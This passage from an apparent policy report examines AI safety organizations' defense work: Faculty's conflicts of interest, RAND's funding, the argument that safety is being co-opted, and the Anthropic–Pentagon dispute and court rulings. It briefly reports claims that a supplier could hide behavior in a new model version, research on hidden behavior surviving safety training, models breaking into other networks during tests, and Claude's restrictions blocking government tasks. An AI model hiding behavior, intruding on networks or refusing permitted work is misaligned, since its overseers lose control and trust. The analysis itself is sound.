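That worry is weaker when Faculty tests a chatbot for the institute, since a favorable result does little for its drone business. The worry would be stronger if the institute started writing standards for military AI, because Faculty could then help set the tests its own products had to pass. A more direct conflict lies outside defense. Faculty resells AI models, notably OpenAI's, and does safety work for OpenAI. If the institute asked Faculty to test an OpenAI model, a bad result could hurt both its resale business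 and its safety work.

Neither kind of conflict shows that Faculty has ever softened a result. To find out, someone would need to compare its tests with another team's tests of the same models. It would also help to know which models Faculty tested for the institute, and whether the institute asked it not to test models from Faculty's own clients.

The growth of Faculty's defense team isn't evidence of mission drift either, because Faculty built the team openly and the company's aim of spreading AI safely is broad enough to include defense work. To judge whether the mission has drifted, we would need to know whether the safety team lost people or independence as the defense team grew, and Faculty hasn't published the figures.

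In March 2026 the consulting firm Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty for an undisclosed price. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, also became Accenture's chief technology officer, and more than 400 employees joined a company of about 784,000, according to Accenture (2026). Losing a single defense client is unlikely to threaten the survival of a company that size. But Accenture sells to governments and businesses worldwide, so an AI test by Faculty could now embarrass many more clients. Any promise Faculty made about conflicts of interest now also depends on Accenture, which did not make it. Accenture's announcement covers Faculty's technical skills and its work for hospitals and drug companies, but does not explain how Accenture will keep testing separate from sales.

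### RAND's donors and the Pentagon

In 2023, the donors who fund much of RAND's AI safety research drew more criticism than its defense clients did. Politico reported in December that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to AI safety. It also reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Critics suspected that Open Philanthropy had used RAND, a trusted defense adviser, to get its own view of AI into federal policy.

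The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee raised a related concern the same month in a letter to NIST, which was about to fund AI safety research outside the government. They complained that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and hadn't faced enough criticism from other experts. They also asked how NIST would choose whom to fund. The press identified RAND as a likely partner.

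RAND says that neither donors nor clients decide its conclusions, and that its studies are reviewed before publication. It could also cite an exercise that its researcher Christopher Mouton and colleagues published in January 2024, in which teams planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some without. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Models have improved enormously since then, so the finding is a poor guide to the danger now. But it is good evidence that RAND would publish an answer that weakened the case for urgent action.

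RAND's president, Jason Matheny, belonged to the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. He stepped down from the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

The answer about donors is weaker on the choice of subjects. A foundation that worries about biological weapons can get many honest studies of them, just as the Navy got a lot of honest oceanography. But RAND's donors also let its AI researchers study questions that no defense office has asked. RAND's reports normally name their funders, so someone could check whether the researchers have done this. They could sort the AI studies by funder and compare the topics and conclusions.

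### The argument that safety is being co-opted

The most detailed case against this kind of work is *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, and her colleague Sarah Myers West. It starts with nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the formal study of technological risk, thought experts should measure risks but society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target a thousand times lower.

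Once society has set a limit, engineers have to show that a system meets it in a particular use. They write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in that use. One common scale sorts protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The least demanding level allows failures in 1 to 10 percent of cases, while the most demanding allows 0.001 to 0.01 percent.

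Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers and safety organizations have kept this vocabulary but changed its meaning. "Safety" now means that a model follows its makers' intentions or won't help someone build a weapon, and "red-teaming" means trying to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A "safety case" may now support a claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe, without quantifying the risk or specifying a particular use. They point out that aviation regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general.

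An official who reads that a model has passed its safety tests may therefore think it has met the old standard. Fear of losing a race with China also makes people reluctant to wait for better evidence. Khlaaf and West think this combination will put unreliable AI into intelligence and targeting, where mistakes kill people and may break the laws of war. They also think it lets technologists decide how many deaths to accept, a decision that belongs to the public.

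The hypothetical language model that summarizes field reports illustrates their concern. It made serious errors in 4 percent of all cases and in 20 percent of cases where the reports contradicted each other. If commanders relied on it the way they rely on a protective system, the 4 percent rate would fall in the lowest band of the engineers' scale and the 20 percent rate would fall outside it. A test of whether the model could help a terrorist wouldn't measure either error rate.

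This part of the argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on Khlaaf and West's view that the existential dangers of AI are speculative. Someone who takes those dangers very seriously can agree that tests for them don't show whether a targeting system works.

The argument that safety organizations have lowered military standards depends on whether officials accept the new tests in place of the old ones. Khlaaf and West's best evidence is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon task force on generative AI that was supposed to create a way of evaluating these models for defense. They say that it evaluated the models' general capabilities instead of using established safety methods, and that a unit for rapid experiments then replaced it. They think the British institute has taken a similar approach. But the institute's known work with the defense laboratory concerns the harm people could do by misusing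 a model, and capability tests are suited to that question. This work would support their claim only if the Ministry of Defence used the results to approve a system for its own troops.

The Pentagon has also shown that it can lower standards without help from AI safety organizations. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon spent on its 2025 contracts with four AI developers, although she accepted that some experimental projects might not need such testing. She also pointed to the cuts at the weapons-testing office. Pete Hegseth made those cuts without a safety institute advising him that the older tests were unnecessary.

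Better evidence would be an approval file in which a general AI evaluation had replaced a test under realistic conditions. Military secrecy makes such files hard to get, so the lack of a public example doesn't show that none exist.

After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during tests, Khlaaf called for independent assessment instead of reliance on the developers' own accounts, in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. She doesn't want evaluators to avoid defense, and she agrees with the people who defend working with the military that somebody competent should test these systems. They disagree about whether the AI safety organizations now offering to do it are independent enough and run the right tests.

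### The argument for working with defense

Defenders of this work argue that armed forces will use AI whether or not safety organizations help them, and that these forces need competent people to test it. If those people refuse, defenders say, the armed forces will hire others who care less about safety.

One organization's refusal is unlikely to stop a large military from adopting a technology that many companies sell. The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google, and by 2025 Google was building AI agents for the military. A refusal could still delay a project that depends on rare skills, or lead officials to reconsider it, so this conclusion is more certain for general software than for a specialized test or weapon.

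The second claim also has some support. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) conducted 15 interviews with British officials and companies for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. Interviewees described the armed forces' ability to check AI systems as "nascent" and "not mature". Several said outside help was "critical" because the forces lacked the skills and resources to do all the work themselves. One thought colleagues saw assurance as "standing still" when they could be delivering something.

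There are reasons to be cautious about these interviews. Some interviewees sell assurance, and the study was meant to help that market grow. The researchers also worked at the Alan Turing Institute, which ministers had been pressing to do more for defense. But it isn't in an official's interest to admit that their own department lacks skills, so the admission is more believable.

Karner and colleagues found that the intelligence agencies, by contrast, had invested in their own testers early, when there were few outside firms to hire, and still did most of the testing themselves. So a defense client that needs competent testers could train its own staff instead of hiring an AI safety organization, though those staff would answer to the same superiors as the people who wanted the system.

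The argument depends on the third claim, which is the weakest. Karner and colleagues give no evidence that the other available testers care less. One of these testers is QinetiQ, a defense company that runs tests at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. Its engineers may know less about language models than an AI safety organization does, but they probably know more about what happens when a weapon fails, so Khlaaf and West might well prefer them.

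The argument for helping the armed forces would be stronger if they couldn't find anyone else, because otherwise no testing would happen. The skills shortage that Karner and colleagues describe makes this plausible. It is less plausible for Faculty's work with Hadean, since many companies can write object-tracking software. If another company would have done the same work equally well, Faculty's participation made little difference. To claim a safety benefit, Faculty would have to show that it built something safer than its rivals would have, or turned down features they would have accepted.

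Adding more contractors can also make oversight harder. Overton (2026) argues in *Britain's military AI revolution* that Britain's armed forces are adopting AI quickly while secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private companies put human control in doubt. Outside testers could help, but only if someone other than the military buyer can see their results.

The two sides' factual claims both bear on how testing changes what an army does. Suppose an army is considering 100 AI systems, of which 20 are faulty. Without outside testing, it is cautious and fields only 40, chosen without knowing which are faulty, so about 8 faulty systems reach the troops. Now suppose a safety organization tests all 100 and catches half of the faulty ones. The army trusts the results and fields the remaining 90, of which 10 are faulty. The organization did honest work, but the troops have more faulty systems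 than they would have had without the tests. It would have had to catch more than 60 percent of the faulty systems to bring the number below 8.

This is the outcome that Khlaaf and West fear. But if the army would have fielded all 100 systems anyway, as defenders of the work assume, the same test cuts the number of faulty systems from 20 to 10, and catching even one would help. How to judge the first case also depends on the organization's mission. The army also gets 80 sound systems instead of 32 in that case, which is an improvement for someone who wants democracies to be well armed and a further loss for someone who wants AI kept out of weapons.

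No defense ministry has published the figures that would show which case is closer to the truth. A ministry could collect them by recording, before each test, whether it planned to field the system and under what limits, and afterward what it did. If the plans almost never changed, the tests would be making little difference. If bad results often kept a system from being fielded, or good results often led a doubtful commander to use one, the ministry would know how much its decisions depended on the tests being right.

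## Contract limits on military use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

An evaluator can tell a military that a system is unsafe for a certain task, but it can seldom stop the military from using it. The system's supplier can also forbid the task in the contract. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon, and the dispute that followed produced an unusually detailed public record of what a use restriction can and can't do.

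### How a use restriction works

If a client breaks a use restriction, the supplier can complain, sue, end the contract or refuse to supply the next version, but only if it finds out about the breach.

Anthropic had little ability to check how the military used Claude. The Pentagon got Claude through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. The limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on part of the dispute. Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that scored each request's risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic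 couldn't change it or shut it down.

The users, their commanders and the contractors who ran the platforms were therefore the most likely to notice a breach. Some of them might have objected, but anyone who told Anthropic about a classified use without permission could have gone to prison.

A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or add filters that block them. These limits work even if nobody reports a breach, but they can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An army would probably be much less patient with a model that refused a request during an operation.

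Even if the supplier could see everything the client did with its model, the two might disagree about what the promise meant. Suppose a contract forbids a ministry to let a model choose targets without a human decision. An officer feeds the model's summaries into another program, which ranks possible targets, and a second officer approves 50 of them in ten minutes, or one every 12 seconds. The supplier could object that this is too little time to make a decision, even though a human approved every target. Unless the contract defines how much review is enough, both positions are defensible.

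### Google's pledge

Google limited its military work through a public pledge that covered all its clients. In June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, it promised not to build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or technology for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge still allowed Google to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

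No single client could negotiate away Google's pledge, but nobody outside the company could enforce it, and Google dropped it in February 2025. Two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Five months later, Google was one of the four developers with a Pentagon agreement for AI agents. Google made the change openly, so this wasn't drift, but a pledge that a company can withdraw at will offers little protection once its leaders stop believing in it.

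### The terms before the dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That June, Anthropic announced it would let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence but kept its bans on other uses, including weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection.

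The Pentagon seemed happy with the arrangement. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Lin's order records no sign that officials saw the remaining restrictions as a security risk at the time.

Two of those restrictions later caused the dispute. One barred lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding. The other barred mass surveillance of Americans.

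Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, it said AI makes possible things that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records for millions of people but have too few analysts to examine them. A model could examine them all, and a better model would make the problem worse.

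### From negotiation to blacklisting

In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude's use with a term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

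The private negotiations stayed polite. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree. Both sides also made their case in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and Hegseth said the Pentagon wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

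On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because forcing Anthropic to supply Claude implied that the military needed a product the label would treat as too dangerous to use.

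Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch to other models.

The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party." Two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

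Anthropic had risked much more than the contract. The July agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was suing the government. Still, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense.

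A private client can usually withdraw only its own business, but the Pentagon could also scare away Anthropic's other clients. Measuring Anthropic's dependence on the Pentagon by the share of income it provides would therefore badly understate the risk.

### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the challenges went to different courts. As Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, one designation rested on section 3252, a law specific to the Pentagon, and the other on section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Lin heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation in San Francisco. Congress had assigned challenges under section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

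Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. The administration then removed the label and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the difficulty of having a court manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

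The final rulings came on August 27 and September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second, a 2-1 decision, in detail.

| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and agencies' compliance with Trump's order | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law |
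| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Need for bad intent | Yes, because the law is aimed at covert attacks | No |
| Reason for the government's action | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Acceptable, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |
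| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Under the narrower one, Lin found nothing covert about a company openly insisting on contract terms, and the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about that law. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the other law's broader definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." On this reading, training each version of Claude to behave in certain ways can count as manipulation.

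The courts disagreed about free speech for reasons the wording doesn't explain. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years and that the Pentagon first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. Hegseth also complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the punishment. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal, not its speech. The narrower penalty in the Washington case helped the government. A client might well remove a product from its own systems after a failed negotiation, but it is hard to see why a contract dispute would require an aircraft maker to stop using Claude in its payroll office. Even so, Lin found the designation itself retaliatory, so the disagreement came partly from how the judges read similar evidence.

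They also disagreed about the technical risk. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic could hide unwanted behavior in a new version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tested each version before using it, and that any AI supplier posed the same risk. The majority answered that the Pentagon couldn't keep using an old version forever. It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

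The concern about hidden behavior is reasonable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can keep a hidden behavior through safety training. But that is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly. To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon needed evidence that the company was more likely than its competitors to supply a model with hidden behavior, and Lin found none beyond a loss of "trust."

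Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", in a list that also included "sabotage", meant something deceptive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words described different threats. Henderson also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

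Her warning matters to any AI safety organization that supplies a model. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks could be excluded, even if it warned the client before signing.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that an American company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that supporters of a rehearing included Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, and a group of Catholic theologians.

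The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. The petition was still undecided in late November, so both rulings remained in force going into December.

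As a result, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon, and military contractors couldn't use Claude on Pentagon work. The effect may have spread beyond Pentagon work, since lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Yet parts of the government still wanted the company's best technology. News reports cited in Lin's order said the Pentagon's National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model around April.

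### The argument about a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The principle behind his accusation is easy to defend, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of a software company. A commander also needs to know in advance that a tool will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government, but the complaint is reasonable. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, planners would have to check all ten lists before combining their tools.

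Michael's best evidence was a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. That arrangement would have given Anthropic an approval role in those cases. Anthropic may have meant it as a concession, since the alternative was no exception at all, but an officer under attack would hardly see it that way. Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for any other approval role.

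The Pentagon also objected to an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, and Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

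A supplier that can't see how a client uses its product has to ask, but asking made the Pentagon trust Anthropic less. An AI safety organization should ask such questions, but a military is likely to be alarmed when a supplier asks about a secret raid.

The word "veto" still overstates what Anthropic had. It couldn't stop an operation, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. When a company won't sell its product for one purpose, the client can still use another company's product for it. A refusal would be closer to a veto if no other product were good enough, or if the client couldn't switch in time. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it did depend on Anthropic for a while.

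The argument about elected leaders supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, a right Anthropic and Lin both accepted, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon had to punish Anthropic. Notice & Comment, a law blog, pointed out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

The Pentagon also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who should decide how the military could use Claude. But a client's current intentions can't replace a contract term, because the next defense secretary may have different ones.

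### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. The company also listed three uses it wouldn't allow: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores.

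OpenAI could promise both because its contract ties the limits largely to existing law and policy. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force and a senior review of some systems, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI's terms might therefore allow a weapon that passed that review, while Anthropic's would have ruled it out. OpenAI said its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon couldn't weaken the limits by changing its policy later. After criticism, OpenAI added a statement that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

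OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters, and involve employees with security clearances. Running only in the cloud should make it harder to build the models into a drone, which may lose its connection in battle. The arrangement also gives OpenAI a better chance of noticing a breach if those employees can see enough and are allowed to tell their managers, which OpenAI hasn't shown publicly.

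Anthropic's contract had stricter wording than OpenAI's, but Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon was following it. OpenAI may see more. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." He was criticizing a rival that had just taken his client, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. A supplier would be better protected with both Anthropic's wording and OpenAI's access, but the Pentagon had just rejected that wording.

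### What Anthropic knew about the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon was still allowed to use Claude while it looked for a replacement. Its main AI targeting system, Maven, reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir now supplied Maven, which had grown out of the project that Google left in 2018.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

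In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. He also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the attack on the school, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). This fits the evidence in Lin's case that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used its models.

If a person approved the strike, it probably didn't breach either of Anthropic's limits, even if Claude helped to select the school. The contract barred weapons that acted alone, but not a model that helped people choose targets. The pace of the campaign also makes it uncertain how carefully people reviewed each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten people were reviewing targets at all times, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. Planners had probably examined many of the targets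 before the war, so the actual review time could be much longer, but a limit on autonomous weapons doesn't set a minimum for it.

Amodei's answer can be read as a sign that the arrangement worked as designed. Armies don't usually tell their suppliers which product contributed to which strike, and there are good security reasons not to. Anthropic had also warned the Pentagon that Claude could not safely be left to kill on its own.

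But an organization that exists to reduce harm from AI needs to know when its own system may have contributed to a disaster. Aircraft makers usually take part in crash investigations so they can learn whether a part failed and fix it in other planes. If Claude misread an old map of Minab, it might make the same mistake for an ambulance service, and Anthropic would have trouble correcting the fault if nobody were allowed to describe it to the company.

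### Did the limits hold, or had Anthropic already drifted?

In one reading of this history, Anthropic did what critics of military work say an AI safety organization won't do. It publicly refused a client's demand that conflicted with its stated purpose, knowing that the client was threatening its business. Amodei couldn't have known on February 26 that a judge would block most of the punishment a month later, so the refusal is strong evidence of independence.

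The refusal cost Anthropic less than it first appeared to. The government told Lin's court that the company's revenue and valuation had grown in the spring, but Lin saw this as little evidence that the measures were harmless, since she had already blocked them. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, its value reached roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. The company had also gained a reputation for standing by its limits. These gains don't make the refusal insincere, but a smaller company that sold mainly to armed forces might not have survived the same month.

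In the other reading, the important changes came before Anthropic's refusal, as its terms moved step by step toward what defense clients wanted. Anthropic let intelligence agencies use Claude in 2024, allowed offensive cyber operations by early 2026, and offered during the negotiations to give up all but two of its remaining restrictions. By the time Anthropic refused, Claude could help with almost any military task that had a person somewhere in the process. Khlaaf and West's co-option argument fits this reading, because Anthropic's reputation for safety could have made officials more comfortable using Claude for targeting.

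The same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. Critics could reasonably ask why it defied the Pentagon over surveillance but gave up a promise closer to its founding purpose.

The second reading is correct that we can learn little from the refusal about the uses Anthropic had already accepted. But that reading doesn't establish drift, because Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work. It announced its first exceptions for intelligence agencies, although the court record documents the later ones better than Anthropic's public statements do. It also dropped the pause commitment openly, and there is no evidence that the Pentagon asked it to.

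The loosened terms deserve more suspicion because defense clients plainly helped bring them about. To judge them, we would want to know what evidence Anthropic had each time it allowed a new use. A change fits Anthropic's purpose if its tests showed that Claude had become reliable enough for the new use, but it looks like drift if Anthropic mainly wanted to keep the client, even though it later refused to go further. The reports about Maven raise this question most sharply, because Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to select targets alone while Claude was apparently helping people select them quickly.

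### The trust and the company's legal form

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares and can choose a majority of the company's board. The trust is supposed to help the board resist commercial pressure.

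There is little evidence that the trust or the company's legal form played a part in the dispute. Amodei wrote the emails, met Hegseth and announced the refusal. Lin's order describes the negotiations at length but does not mention the trust. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which is close to the language of its legal form. But an ordinary company can also turn down a contract that its leaders think is wrong or bad for its reputation.

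Anthropic's legal form may have helped Amodei refuse. Directors who backed him had less reason to fear a shareholder lawsuit, and a board chosen partly by people with no shares may have been less likely to overrule him. We can't tell whether this mattered, because Amodei wanted to refuse anyway. A harder test of the trust would come if a chief executive wanted to accept a client's demand that the trustees thought betrayed the company's purpose.

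The trust's role in the change to the pause commitment is more worrying. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. So the trust probably had a chance to object when Anthropic weakened the policy, but it didn't prevent the change. The trustees may have thought the new policy was better. If they disagreed, they didn't say so publicly.

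Outsiders have little power to enforce Anthropic's public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance it against profit, and in a listed company they need at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Iranian families whose children died in Minab and Americans who fear surveillance have no standing under that rule. Anthropic's new shareholders can sue if they own enough stock, but many may prefer that the company settle with the Pentagon.

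## Which safeguards worked, and against what

Anthropic could hold to its contract limits partly because it had many other customers. Most of the other safeguards in these cases also depended on something else to work. The table shows the closest thing to a test of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Threat it addresses | Case that tested it | Result | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on income from one client | Dependence on the client's money | No direct test; the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had no cap | Military work reached about 64% of SRI's revenue by 1965 | Clients that answer to the same superior; dependence on data instead of money |
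| Reserves or endowment | Sudden loss of a client | Alan Turing Institute, 2025 | Reserves could replace the main grant for about seven months; leaders accepted the minister's priorities within days | A client that can wait longer than the money lasts |
| Several sponsors | One sponsor's power over findings or survival | Weapons Systems Evaluation Group; JASON | The group reported bad news about missiles; JASON twice replaced a lost sponsor | An assumption that all the sponsors share; one contract through which all of them pay |
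| Control of membership and leadership | A client that picks agreeable people | JASON, 2002; Operations Research Office, 1961 | JASON kept its rule; the Army moved the office's staff to a new body under a new head | Hiring the same staff through another organization |
| Conflict-of-interest screening | Personal stakes in a contractor | Dennis Blair at IDA, 2006 | Blair stepped down after a watchdog publicized his board seat | Ties to the sponsor, which the rules don't treat as a conflict |
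| Publication rights | Suppressed findings | Scale AI and the US AI center, 2026 | Scale published test results while the center released nothing | Classification; the evaluator's own caution |
| Legal separation of defense work | Secrecy and military priorities spreading to open research | MIT and Stanford, from 1969 | Campuses became more open; the laboratories stayed heavily military | Shared staff or funders; no limits on the new body |
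| Use restrictions | Uses that conflict with the supplier's purpose | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic kept its two limits; the Pentagon excluded it | Uses the supplier can't see; narrow wording; another supplier |
| Protected staff dissent | Managers who have adopted the client's view | Alan Turing Institute, 2025 | A regulator opened a case and gave advice; the turn to defense continued | Opt-outs that remove the objectors; secrecy laws |
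| Outside review | Drift that insiders don't see or won't report | American Psychological Association, 2015 | A reviewer with access to emails found secret coordination, ten years late | Reviewers whom the client chooses; reviews that come too late |

### Safeguards that stopped one threat and left another

Legal separation has one of the clearest records, because two universities tried it at about the same time and got similar results. It protected open research on campus but did little to limit military work in the laboratories that left. An AI safety organization that plans a defense subsidiary should decide whether it wants only to protect its own research or also to keep the subsidiary to a safety purpose. For the second goal, the subsidiary will need its own rules and a board willing to enforce them.

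Control over membership worked for JASON because its professors didn't need the money, but it failed at the Operations Research Office because the analysts there depended on their pay. AI testers are more like the professors, since they can easily find other jobs. METR's founder, Barnes, says in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for researchers. A tester with an offer from one of those companies has little reason to fear a ministry. But a quarrel with a ministry could then drive away an evaluator's best people, even if the ministry hires none of them, and the first to leave may be the ones who stood up to it.

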